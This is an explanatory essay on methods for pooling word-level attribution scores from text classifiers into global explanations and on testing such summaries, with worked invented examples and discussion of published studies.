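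Their solution is a simple model of how anchors arise. It assumes that each class has two lists of word probabilities, q for real anchors and p for ordinary words. When Anchor marks a word, the mark is correct with probability α, and the word then comes from q. Otherwise the mark is a mistake, and the word comes from p like any unmarked word. A word's expected share of all the anchors is therefore αq(w) + (1 − α)p(w). The best estimate of p(w) is the word's share of the non-anchors. Solving for q(w) gives the new score:

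q(w) = (1/α) × A⁺(w)/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻(w)/ΣA⁻

The sums run over all words in texts of that class. Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of the anchors minus its share of the non-anchors. If scores are negative, they add a constant so the values can be used as probabilities without changing the order.

Suppose that the polite requests contain 500 anchors and 4,500 other words, with these invented counts:

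| Word | Anchor | Not an anchor | Root-sum | Average | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 45 | 405 | **6.71** | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| please | 40 | 60 | 6.32 | 0.40 | **0.147** |
| kudos | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0.004 |

"The" makes up 9% of the anchors and 9% of the other words, as we would expect if all its anchors were mistakes. "Please" makes up 8% of the anchors but only 1.3% of the rest, so it moves to the top. "Kudos" has too few anchors to matter.

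But "the" still gets 0.09, its ordinary share of the text, and that would put it ahead of a real cue with 15 anchors and 5 other occurrences (0.059). The formula reduces the advantage of common words without removing it. The same thing happens with real data. These are the top five words for two classifiers of Amazon reviews:

| Formula | Toy reviews classified as not spam | Home and kitchen reviews classified as spam |
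|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small | great, love, best, excellent, perfect |
| Root-sum | not, but, it, the, disappointment | great, love, best, good, and |
| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains | castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar |

The probabilistic formula removed "the" from the top ten words for toy reviews but kept "it" and "would". The change was larger for tweets about the coronavirus, where the root-sum ranked "corona" among the top 20 words for positive tweets and the probabilistic formula ranked it around 750th.

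Mor and colleagues compared the formulas on these two sets of reviews and two sets of tweets, using texts of at most 200 characters. In their version of the removal test, the average did worst, and the root-sum and homogeneity weighting did about as well as the new formula. They argue that the new formula's lists are still more useful, in a way the test does not capture. They may be right, but their argument depends on how the lists read to a person. If removing "it" and "the" does lower the classifier's probability, a list without those words is tidier but not necessarily more faithful to the classifier.

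The average did badly here after doing well in 2019, probably in large part because the two tests differed, although the explanation methods and the data differed too. Van der Linden and colleagues removed words from every text. In a request that contains "the" and "please" but not "kudos", the average rightly removes "please" first, even though "kudos" tops its overall list, while the root-sum wastes its first removal on "the". Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 words on the list. A list of rare words then affects hardly any texts, however much each word matters where it occurs, so the average can produce a useless top 20 even if it orders the words within a text well. The root-sum suffers less in this test because common words like "the" take up only a few of the 20 places.

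Another baseline ranked words without using Anchor, scoring each word by the proportion of texts containing it that the classifier had put in the class. The probabilistic formula did better than this baseline, which suggests that the explanations add something to simple counting. The baseline was weak, though, because any word that occurs only once gets a perfect score if the classifier put that text in the class.

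Mor and colleagues also wrote short sentences containing top words, appended each sentence to all the texts of the opposite class, and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. "It is just a small item" lowered accuracy on spam reviews of toys by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". "I bought hand sanitizers" lowered accuracy on the coronavirus tweets by 44%, compared with 2% without "hand". These words strongly affect the classifiers, but "hand" was also at the top of the root-sum list, so the experiment does not show which formula is better.

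### Log-odds with a prior

Political scientists had the same trouble with common and rare words when they compared raw word counts. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's word proportions from the other's, words like "to" and "the" dominated the lists. When they used odds ratios, rare words ranked highest, such as the stem "bankruptci", which came from a dispute over a bankruptcy bill.

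They argue that the usual remedies are poor. A stop list, which removes common function words, would have deleted "her", which is not a neutral word in a debate about abortion. It would also have moved "Senate" up the ranking, although that word is merely frequent. A minimum count removes the rarest words, but words just above the minimum then fill the top of the ranking. Mor and colleagues use both, dropping stop words and words that occur fewer than five times, partly to save time.

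Monroe and colleagues instead ask how certain the difference is. They add a prior, which works as if they had mixed some ordinary text into each party's speeches, and divide the difference by its standard error:

δ(w) = log[ (y₁ + a) / (n₁ + a₀ − y₁ − a) ] − log[ (y₂ + a) / (n₂ + a₀ − y₂ − a) ]

z(w) = δ(w) / √[ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a) ]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two collections, n₁ and n₂ are the collections' total word counts, a is the word's count in the added text, and a₀ is the length of that text. In the Senate data, using the prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republican top 20 and added words such as "infant" and "brutal".

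Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to attribution scores in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*. Their classifier detects chatbots that pose as customers in conversations about hotels and travel. They put every word with a score towards "AI" in one collection and every word with a score towards "human" in the other.

For the politeness classifier, the collections would contain words with scores towards "polite" and towards "impolite". Suppose each has 10,000 words, and the prior adds 1,000 words of ordinary text, in which "the" has a count of 50, "please" 1 and "kudos" 0.01. (The prior counts are expected frequencies, so they can be fractions.) If half the scores of "the" are positive and half negative, and all those of the other two words are positive, the results are:

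| Word | Towards "polite" | Towards "impolite" | Log-odds ratio δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 450 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| please | 100 | 0 | 4.62 | 4.60 |
| kudos | 1 | 0 | 4.62 | 0.46 |

"Please" and "kudos" have nearly the same log-odds ratio, but the evidence for "please" is much stronger, and the z-score reflects this. The formula also preserves direction by giving negative values to cues for "impolite".

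The z-score's drawback is that it ignores the size of the scores. If each of the 100 scores for "please" were 0.001 instead of 0.08, its z-score would be the same. SHAP and similar methods give nearly every word some score, so a slight but consistent tendency in a common word could look like strong evidence. One could leave out small scores, but the ranking would then depend on the cut-off.

Yuan and colleagues also adapted the formula of Mor and colleagues, replacing anchor counts with the counts in their two collections. They tested both formulas by removing up to 20 top words, and found that pooling separately by dialogue act (what an utterance does) worked better than pooling everything. Results were lower for texts classified as human. They attribute this to the greater variety of human language, so a list of 20 words overlaps less with any one text. A good ranking can therefore get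 a low result on this test if the class has many different cues.

Their rankings include phrases, each scored by the average of its words' scores. Phrases can overlap, so "looking forward to it!", "looking forward" and "forward" can all appear on the same list. For display, they drop any phrase that contains one listed phrase and is part of another, which here removes "looking forward". They also merge phrases whose ends overlap by at least two words.

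### What does pooling cost?

Pooling requires an explanation for every text, and Anchor evaluates each word in a text separately. For each word, it runs the classifier many times on altered copies of the text. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run the published Anchor software on 10,000 documents. Improving the code reduced this to just over an hour, which was still too slow for exploring a classifier interactively.

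They therefore also changed the procedure to start with the texts that the classifier is most confident about and to keep a provisional list of the top 20 words, which the user can look at while the program runs. The program skips any word that could not reach the list even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, which cuts the running time by 30–40%. In one example, the list after a few seconds did better on the removal test than the finished root-sum and average lists, which took ten minutes.

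Other ways to reduce computation make the individual results less reliable, in the hope that pooling will even out the errors. Choosing each replacement word from 50 candidates instead of 500 did no harm and sometimes improved the lists. The same was true of requiring less statistical confidence before calling a word an anchor, except for positive tweets in one dataset. Lowering the precision threshold for words that had often been anchors before did the most harm, perhaps because a word mistakenly called an anchor a few times early on is then more likely to be called one again.

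Together, these changes made pooling up to 30 times faster. Mor and colleagues describe the loss of quality as very mild, but their detailed results are mixed. In one set of comparisons, the faster versions generally matched or beat the slower one on the removal test, except for a clear drop on positive coronavirus tweets. In another, using all the changes together generally lowered the results.

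The fast and slow versions shared about 80% of their top words, so about four words in a list of 20 differed. This hardly matters to a developer who wants a quick look at a spam filter, if the new words affect the classifier just as much. It matters more to a linguist who wants to know whether a word predicted by a theory is on the list.

Another option is an explanation method that needs less computation. Dhaubhadel and colleagues had used LIME in earlier work on cancer reports, but found that getting stable results for such long texts took too much computation. They switched to multiplying each input number by its gradient, which requires no altered copies of the text, and pooled about 13,000 explanations. However, they used the gradient at the text itself, which has the weakness that integrated gradients was designed to avoid.

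## When does one ranking for the whole dataset mislead?

In "Could you add a source?", the word "could" softens what would otherwise be an order. In "You could have added a source", it is part of a reproach. Suppose a politeness classifier has learned the difference, so that "could" scores +0.20 towards "polite" in 50 requests and −0.20 in 50 reproaches. Compare it with two other words (all the numbers are invented):

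| Word | Scores in 100 texts | Average | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| could | +0.20 in 50, −0.20 in 50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| thanks | +0.20 in all | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| about | 0 in all | 0 | 0 |

Ranking words by average score gives "could" the same rank as "about", which the classifier ignores, while ranking them by average absolute score gives it the same rank as "thanks", which always makes a text more polite. Reporting both averages distinguishes the three words, but a word that scored +0.40 in 25 texts, −0.40 in 25 and 0 in the other 50 would have the same two averages as "could". A histogram of the scores shows the difference, because "could" has two peaks and the other word has three.

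The histogram reveals that "could" has two uses but not what distinguishes them. To find out, a researcher can group the scores by some other property of the texts and calculate how much of the variation lies between the groups:

share explained = variance of the group averages / variance of all the scores

With each group weighted by its size, grouping by whether "you" comes before or after "could" explains all of the variation here. If both uses are equally common on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, grouping by site explains none of it.

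Some studies explain whichever class the classifier predicted, which can hide the two uses even in a histogram. If the classifier called the reproaches impolite, "could" scores +0.20 towards "polite" in the requests and +0.20 towards "impolite" in the reproaches, so the two peaks merge. Pooling each predicted class separately, or always scoring towards the same class, avoids this.

Averaging over the whole dataset can also hide a word's effect in a small subgroup. Suppose "kindly" scores −0.30 in 10 requests from Indian editors and +0.05 in 90 requests from everyone else. The average is +0.015, so the word looks harmless, and auditors would find the problem only if they had some information about who wrote the requests.

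Scores can also cancel before anyone pools them, which is why "bad" had a Shapley value close to zero in the hotel review. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes this effect and a related problem. Its example is a model that uses one pair of features when a third feature is negative and a different pair when it is positive. When the third feature is negative, the second pair can still get nonzero Shapley values even though the model ignores it, because the calculation includes cases where the third feature is missing and could have had either sign. The same problem could arise in a classifier that treats questions and statements differently, and grouping the explanations afterwards would not fully correct it.

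### Showing a few texts

One alternative to a ranking is to show people a few well-chosen explanations. Submodular pick, the selection method introduced with LIME, chooses texts whose explanations together contain as many of the important words as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on crowd workers with their two newsgroup classifiers, the original and the one trained without many of the misleading words. Each worker saw six-word explanations of six messages and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. Workers were right considerably more often when submodular pick had chosen the messages than when they were chosen at random.

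In a second experiment, workers looked at ten explanations at a time and marked words for the classifier to ignore. After three rounds, they had removed an average of 200 words when the explanations were chosen by submodular pick and 157 when they were chosen at random. The classifiers from the submodular pick group did better on the web pages. This is good evidence that the method helps people find shortcuts.

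Submodular pick is less suited to finding words that are used in more than one way. After it has chosen a request with "could", that word adds nothing to the score of a reproach with "could", so the second use appears only if the reproach contains other important words. The method also doesn't report how many texts each chosen explanation represents.

### Grouping the explanations

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, address that last problem with a method called GAM. It has four steps:

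1. Take the absolute value of every score and divide by the total, so that each explanation adds up to 1.
2. Calculate a distance between every pair of explanations, based on how differently they rank the features.
3. Sort the explanations into a chosen number of clusters, each built around its most central member.
4. Report that central explanation for each cluster, together with the cluster's size.

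One of their two distances is

d = Σ wᵢ wⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of features that the two explanations rank in opposite order, and wᵢ is the product of feature i's scores in the two explanations. Disagreements about minor features therefore count for little.

Ibrahim and colleagues first tested GAM on artificial data in which only feature A predicted the class for half of the cases and only feature B for the other half. GAM found clusters of 953 and 1,047 cases, with 93% of the importance on A in the first and 95% on B in the second. A single ranking would have shown A and B as roughly equally important, although hardly any individual prediction depended on both. When A was the useful feature in 75% of cases, the clusters contained 72% and 28% of the data.

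However, clusters don't always represent distinct patterns. On a mushroom dataset, GAM produced three clusters with nearly the same top features, and odour ranked first in all three.

GAM would not separate the two uses of "could" by their signs, because its first step removes the signs. Its distance measure also has a problem with text, because Ibrahim and colleagues designed it for tables, where every feature appears in every explanation. If two texts have no scored words in common, every product wᵢ is zero and so is the distance, as though the explanations were identical.

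Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, developed a version for text. They represent each text by a list of numbers, one for each word in the classifier's vocabulary. Only the text's five highest-scoring words keep their scores, and the rest are set to zero. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the texts. The scores measure the size of the gradient and have no sign, but different uses of a word can still end up in different clusters if different words score highly alongside it.

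In one study, researchers sorted 2,500 film reviews that a classifier had labelled negative into five clusters. The largest held 71% of the reviews, and its top words were "terrible", "horrible", "boring", "recommend" and "dull". Another held only 5%, with the top terms "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because its reviews included ratings such as "4 / 10" that directly revealed the sentiment. In a single ranking of the whole dataset, "terrible" and "boring" could easily have pushed these digits far down the list.

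A text search found 245 reviews with such ratings in the sample. The cluster contained half of them, and 98% of the reviews in the cluster had a rating. Clustering the texts without explanations worked much worse. In the best of three attempts, only 16% of a cluster's reviews had ratings. Most of the rated reviews that the cluster missed had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring terms. The explanation method also mattered, since integrated gradients performed poorly on this task.

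Ebert and colleagues also looked at a classifier of toxic comments on Wikipedia. The classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. They clustered all 487 test comments that mentioned "gay" and found groups of non-toxic comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" were also among the top five words. A single score for "gay" would have hidden the role of these contexts. The clusters suggest which words to test, but confirming that "LGBT" changes the effect of "gay" would require editing comments and rerunning the classifier.

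When a word's effect depends on other words, two explanation methods may give it different scores because they handle interactions differently. *GRANITE* (2026) therefore divides the data into regions where the two explanations agree as closely as possible.

### Groups chosen in advance

Sometimes theory already suggests the groups. Requests and reproaches are different speech acts, so a linguist might pool them separately. Yuan and colleagues grouped words by dialogue act for their detector of chatbots posing as customers. A program labelled the acts in each message, such as asking for a hotel or giving a number of travellers, and matched each act with the words that expressed it. They then ranked the words separately for each act. To explain a new message, their system combines the top words for the acts in that message.

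When customers stated their travel needs, phrases such as "any options?" and "any recommendations?" pointed to a chatbot, while "my wife" and "friends" pointed to a human. Pooling by act did better in the removal test for both datasets, both classes and both ranking formulas, with p < 0.05 each time.

Part of this advantage probably comes from the test's design. The list for the whole dataset is the same for every message, while the list by act changes with the message's act and is therefore more likely to contain words that occur in the message. The result shows that the lists by act are more relevant to individual messages, but showing that words have different effects in different acts would require comparing the same word's scores across acts. Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for each average. If 100 occurrences of "could" were spread evenly over 20 acts, each average would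 use five.

### Keeping a few local models

LIME's explanation of a text is a small linear model, so it can also make predictions for other inputs. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, use this to reduce hundreds of local models to a handful. They define the coverage of a set S of local models as

C(S, ε) = (number of inputs for which at least one model in S has an error of ε or less) / (number of inputs)

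where the error is the difference between the local model's output and that of the classifier. In the example of "could", a model that gives the word its average score of 0 is wrong by 0.20 in all 100 texts. With ε = 0.05, its coverage is zero even if it is right about everything else. A model that gives "could" +0.20 covers the 50 requests, and adding one that gives it −0.20 covers the reproaches as well. Unlike GAM's clusters, these models keep the signs.

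The program builds the set one model at a time, as submodular pick does with texts, and has the same 63% guarantee. Other versions minimise the average error or balance the two aims. In tests on twelve datasets, about five models often did as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better.

The results for Adult, a dataset of census records, show why coverage is worth reporting. A single linear model for all the records had a lower average error on new data than even the full set of local models, but it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the records. The local models may have done worse on new data because the program applied to each new record the model assigned to the most similar known record, which was not necessarily the best choice.

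All twelve datasets were tables, and text would be harder. A LIME model of one request has coefficients only for the words in that request, so it can't predict much about a request with different words. The method would probably need local models built on features that most texts share, such as whether the text contains a greeting or a question.

### Should importance be computed directly?

All these methods begin with explanations of single inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, instead start with the whole dataset and ask how much each feature helps the model to predict correctly. For a set S of features, they define

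v(S) = average loss with no features − average loss with only the features in S

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Their measure, SAGE, is the Shapley value of each feature for this v.

This differs from averaging ordinary scores. Suppose, for example, that the loss is the square of (1 − the probability of the correct class), and consider only the effect of adding "could" last. In a polite request, "could" raises the probability of "polite" from 0.50 to 0.70, so the loss falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. In an impolite reproach, it raises the probability of "impolite" from 0.50 to 0.70, so the loss again falls by 0.16. The two uses no longer cancel, because both reduce the loss.

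Covert and colleagues show that SAGE can be computed by pooling, as the average of the Shapley values for single inputs, if those values explain the loss and not the classifier's output. Computing SAGE directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer runs of the model. They criticise the average absolute SHAP value because it is not tied to how well the model performs.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose "could" moves the classifier just as strongly in new data but in the wrong direction half the time. The loss falls by 0.16 in one half and rises by 0.24 in the other, so the average reduction is −0.04. A SAGE score near zero would correctly indicate that the word doesn't help, but an auditor might conclude that the classifier hardly uses it. SAGE also needs correct labels, and it gives "could" a single number, which doesn't show that the word has two uses.

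A feature with a low average absolute score can still affect the classifier's output. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every input in the data. SHAP also runs the function on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and they chose the outputs there so that the feature's contributions cancelled. They proved that after shuffling each column of the data separately and then computing the scores, a small average does mean that the feature has little effect. For text, this shuffling would turn requests into random collections of words, so the guarantee would depend on scores computed on texts that nobody writes.

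### Can local and global importance agree?

It would be odd if a model of loan repayment relied heavily on age overall but not for any individual borrower. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) use this example in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* to motivate two requirements. The value of a set of features for the whole dataset should be the average of its values for single inputs, and the importance of a feature should be averaged in the same way.

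They proved that these requirements conflict with a measure called MCI, which defines a feature's importance as the most it adds to any set of other features. MCI is meant for scientists studying data, who don't want to overlook a useful feature just because another one carries the same information. The requirements conflict with MCI because the maximum of an average can differ from the average of the maximums. Suppose a word adds 0.40 on its own and nothing alongside "please" in one text, and the reverse in another. Its importance is 0.40 in each text. But averaged over the two texts, it adds 0.20 on its own and 0.20 alongside "please", so its importance for the dataset is only 0.20.

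Pooling can still be consistent under the theorem. Shapley values involve only sums and averages, so they meet both requirements, which is why SAGE can equal an average of local values. The average absolute SHAP value may still be a useful summary, but because it uses absolute values, in general it is not the Shapley value of anything measured on the whole dataset.

### The cost of exact answers

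Another argument for the direct approach is based on how hard explanations are to compute. It concerns sets of features that are enough to determine the classifier's decision. Anchors almost meet this condition. For a single input x, the relevance of a feature set K is the probability that the classifier gives x the same class as a random input that matches x on K. The relevance of K for the whole dataset is the average of this probability over all x.

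Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that averaging makes the problem much easier. For a single text, adding a feature to K can lower the relevance. For example, if the classifier calls a text polite although it contains "you could have", adding those words to K makes a match with other texts less likely. Averaged over all texts, adding a feature never lowers the relevance, so a program can remove unnecessary features one at a time and quickly reach a set from which no more can be removed. This works for any classifier if the calculation uses a fixed dataset. For single inputs, the same task is NP-hard even for decision trees, so a fast method that always works is very unlikely to exist.

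*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) extends this result from a fixed dataset to all possible inputs, assuming the features are independent. Its algorithm finds a set of at most k features whose relevance is close to the best possible. The running time grows moderately with the total number of features but very steeply with k. On neural networks trained on nine tables with 8 to 20 features, the algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a simple method that adds one feature at a time. The simple method was never more than 0.018 below the best relevance, and it took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took minutes. With about 60 features, the new algorithm took hours.

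So far, the result matters more for theory than for text classifiers, whose thousands of words are far from independent. The hardness results also don't apply directly to LIME or SHAP scores, which measure something different. A set such as {"could", "have"} would show only that these words largely determine the decision, not which way each combination of them pushes it.

Pooled local scores keep the direction, and a researcher who has stored them can regroup them by speech act, site or author without running the classifier again. Amoukou and Brunel combine the two approaches in a method called R-LOCO. They leave out each feature in turn, retrain the model, and measure how much worse the prediction for each input becomes. They then cluster the inputs by these differences and report the average importance within each cluster. This requires one retrained model per feature, which is manageable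 for a table with 20 columns but not for a vocabulary of thousands of words.

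## How can a general statement about the classifier be tested?

People usually summarise rankings and clusters in sentences such as "the classifier treats thanks as a sign of politeness". A sentence like this covers texts that nobody has looked at, so it may be wrong, and people often don't notice how far they have gone beyond the explanations they read. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of single decisions on credit card limits. The participants generally read the explanations correctly, but when an explanation lacked information they wanted, they often filled the gap with assumptions about how it worked. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that even people who understood an explanation well over-generalised it and were overconfident about the result.

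The alternative is to state the generalisation so precisely that a program can count how often it holds.

### Rules with a range

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, do this with rules about attribution scores. A rule has two parts, a condition that picks out the words it covers and a range in which it predicts their scores will fall. For example, the rule "negation words have negative scores" covers "not", "no" and "nothing", and its range is everything below zero. Three numbers describe how good a rule is:

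coverage = P[ the rule covers w ]

validity = P[ s(w) is in the range, given that the rule covers w ]

sharpness = 1 − P[ s(w′) is in the range ]

Here w and w′ are words drawn at random from the dataset, counting every occurrence separately, and s is the score. If the range differs from word to word, sharpness is the average over the words the rule covers.

Validity is the number people care about most, but it is easy to raise by widening a rule's range. A rule whose range runs from the lowest to the highest score in the dataset is always valid, because every word's score falls within it, but it is uninformative and has zero sharpness.

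Suppose that "memorable" scores 0.40 towards "positive" in one film review, and a reader concludes that strongly positive words score at least that much. The table shows how this rule might do on a whole dataset, along with a version that has a much wider range (the numbers are invented):

| Predicted score of strongly positive words | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 2% | 5% | 99.5% |
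| −0.05 or more | 2% | 90% | 30% |

The first rule is false but still informative. Only 0.5% of all words score 0.40 or more, and strongly positive words do so ten times as often. The second rule has high validity mostly because its range is wide. Since 70% of all words score −0.05 or more, knowing that a word is strongly positive adds only 20 percentage points. It therefore helps to compare validity with 1 − sharpness, which is the validity the same range would have if the condition were irrelevant.

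The right lower limit depends on the purpose. Raising it makes the rule more specific but can only reduce its validity. A linguist who wants to know the direction of an effect can set the limit at zero, while an auditor looking for words that can decide a case on their own needs a high one.

A better condition can sometimes improve both numbers. Take the politeness classifier for which "could" scores +0.20 in 50 requests with "could you" and −0.20 in 50 reproaches with "you could". Suppose that 95% of all scores in the dataset lie between −0.25 and 0.25, and 3% are 0.15 or more (these numbers are invented too):

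| Rule | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| "could" scores between −0.25 and 0.25 | 100% | 5% |
| "could" scores 0.15 or more | 50% | 97% |
| "could" scores 0.15 or more when "you" comes next | 100% | 97% |

The third rule covers only half as many words as the others, so another rule must cover the reproaches. Two valid, precise rules describe the classifier better than one that is vague or wrong half the time.

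### Writing rules on some texts and testing them on others

A person who adjusts a range until it fits the scores they can see will also fit scores that arose by chance. It is therefore best to write the rules using one part of the explained texts, the construction set, and test them on the rest, the evaluation set.

Zhou and colleagues criticise the common practice of basing an informal understanding of a classifier on a handful of explanations. Even ten explanations of 20-word reviews would include only about four of the strongly positive words that the rule from "memorable" covers.

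Describing a whole classifier takes several rules. Their combined validity depends mostly on the rules for common words, so the validity of each rule needs to be reported separately. Some words meet the conditions of more than one rule ("not" is both a negation and a very common function word), so whoever writes the rules has to decide which rule applies.

People can also use rules to check assumptions they make before pooling. For example, someone who plans to drop stop words such as "the" can first test whether those words have scores close to zero.

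When Zhou and colleagues studied a classifier of film reviews, they were surprised to find that negative words had sharper effects than positive words. *Unpacking black-box models* (Zewe, 2022) reports Zhou's suggestion that reviewers may be trying to be polite when they criticise a film. This may be true, but it is a hypothesis about reviewers, so no rule about attribution scores can test it. The article also describes how an auditor could use the method to look for gender bias, by testing whether male pronouns have positive scores and female pronouns negative ones.

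The main drawback is the human effort required. Zewe reports that writing rules can take hours, although the software helps users adjust them. Zhou and colleagues have released the software for use with other classifiers.

A rule about rare words may rest on very few cases. If it covers 25 words in the evaluation set and holds for 20 of them, its validity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. The interval should be wider still if several of the words come from the same text. Also, anyone who tests enough rules will find some that pass by luck. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), which tests large numbers of machine-generated hypotheses on held-out data, handles this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 hypotheses, each has to reach p <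 0.001 instead of p < 0.05.

### Checking the classifier's decisions

Validity measures how well a rule describes the scores. An explanation method could ignore the classifier and give each word its rating from a list of positive and negative words. The rule "positive words have positive scores" would then be perfectly valid and quite sharp, but we would learn nothing about the classifier from it. Real methods do better than that, but a test that uses only their scores can't measure how much better.

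Another option is to test general statements against the classifier's decisions. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, did this for six classifiers, for tasks that included spam, sentiment, toxicity and sarcasm. For each one, they chose 16 indicators on a construction set, gave each indicator a weight, and froze the resulting rule. They then counted how often it chose the same class as the classifier on new texts, a measure they call fidelity:

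fidelity = P[ class chosen by the rule = class chosen by the classifier ]

When the indicators were the presence or absence of 16 words, average fidelity was 71.7%. Always choosing the more common class would have given 50% to 57%, depending on the task. The word rules worked very well for spam text messages (92.3%) but poorly for toxic comments (61.0%).

Rules with 16 indicators from inside the classifier reached 88.8% on average. J-Miner translates the classifier's internal activity into words, but only about 10% of the indicators active in a text matched a word in it. For example, it found "amazing" at "soooo" in "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". Even a well-chosen list of 16 words would probably miss much of what these classifiers respond to.

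High fidelity can also be misleading. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a rule that always predicts the correct label will agree with it 95% of the time, even if the two use completely different cues. Gao and colleagues therefore separately tested the rules on 281 texts that the classifiers had got wrong. The word rules matched 50.9% of these decisions, about as many as random guessing would, and the J-Miner rules matched 66.2%. Checking against a classifier's errors is a much harder test, and a good one for any general statement about the classifier.

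They also tested whether their rules could predict the effect of an edit. For each text, they picked the indicator that contributed most to the rule's result, predicted which way the classifier's output would move without it, and deleted the words where it had appeared. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words. On all six tasks, the output moved in the predicted direction more often than with random deletions, by an average of 12 percentage points. In one toxic comment, deleting "dark" and "shameless" changed the decision to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. This method tests the classifier's behaviour without relying on attribution scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one indicator, because an edit can affect several at once.

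A general statement about the classifier can be tested against both the explanations' scores and the classifier's decisions. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) build rules for tabular data from features that often score highly together. They measure how often the rules agree with the classifier and how many cases the rules cover. They also check whether the rule that applies to a case uses the features that the case's explanation marked as important, since a rule can agree with the classifier while relying on other features.

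### Statements in ordinary language

"The classifier treats complaints as impolite" is harder to test, because a program can't simply look up whether a text is a complaint. Recent work usually uses a language model to judge each text.

*Label Forensics* uses this approach for classifiers that report only a label, with no probabilities. It doesn't need attribution scores. A language model first writes sentences around words from a dictionary database, and the program sorts them by the label that the classifier gives them. From these it selects a set S of typical sentences for each class. A language model describes them, as mentioned earlier, and a second model checks each description d:

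hit rate(d) = (sentences in S that imply d with a score of at least 0.6) / (sentences in S)

For an emotion classifier, the descriptions were nearly the same as the official labels, such as "joy, cheerfulness" for joy. For other classifiers, the method gave some strange descriptions, such as "brightness, cleanliness" for legitimate messages in a spam filter, "theft, fraud" for very negative sentiment, and "fulfillment, prerequisites" for attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

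The hit rate is too weak a test to rule out descriptions like these. It is measured on the same sentences from which the language model derived the description, and it ignores the other classes. For example, "is an English sentence" would get a perfect hit rate for every class of an English spam filter. The paper's headline figure of 92.24% doesn't test the description either, because it measures how often the classifier gave newly sampled sentences the expected label, regardless of how that label was described.

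*Label Forensics* also describes an undocumented classifier from the Hugging Face website whose labels were just 0 and 1. The paper concluded that they meant negative and positive sentiment. The sample sentences make this plausible, but there was no documentation to check it against.

Comparing two classes fixes part of the problem. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) shows a model one text from each group and asks whether the description fits the first better than the second. It then swaps the texts and asks again:

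score(d) = ½ × [ V(d, x₁, x₀) − V(d, x₀, x₁) + 1 ]

V is 1 if the model outputs yes and 0 if it outputs no. x₁ comes from the group that d is supposed to describe, and x₀ comes from the other group. A description that fits both groups equally well scores 0.5 on average, and so does any description if the model always outputs yes.

A description can also be too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features inside language models, tests separately for descriptions that are too broad and too narrow. One test generates new examples from the description and measures whether they activate the feature, which penalises descriptions that are too broad. The other checks whether the description fits examples known to activate the feature, which penalises descriptions that are too narrow. For the politeness classifier, a researcher could have a language model write 100 complaints and count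 how many the classifier calls impolite, then count how many of the texts the classifier calls impolite are complaints. *SAGE* (2025), which is unrelated to the importance measure of the same name, uses similar tests and makes its predictions on examples that were not used to write the description.

Entailment can also help to build statements out of per-example explanations. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, studied language models that label prompts as harmful or harmless. One of their examples is a cooking question about cutting the heads off fish, which the model wrongly labelled harmful. Their method works as follows:

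1. A language model suggests reasons for and against the label, such as "cutting off heads" and "culinary context".
2. LIME finds the words that influenced the decision, and another model discards any reason that these words don't support.
3. The program groups similar reasons from many prompts and gives each group a common name, merging only the reasons that imply the name.
4. The result is a list of rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y".

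Gajcin and colleagues then measured fidelity on seven datasets. The rules agreed with one model on 71% to 98% of prompts and with another on 57% to 97%. Removing the entailment check from step 3 usually lowered the agreement, but in one case raised it from 56% to 73%. In that case, however, the rules' F1 fell from 0.60 to zero. F1 is high only if the rules find most members of a class and wrongly include few others. Presumably the rules had stopped finding harmful prompts, and agreement rose only because most prompts in that dataset were harmless.

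Accurate rules may still be of little use to readers. Eighteen people tried to predict the labels of ten prompts after seeing either these rules or a simpler set based on single words. They were right 60% of the time with these rules and 58% with the simpler set, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

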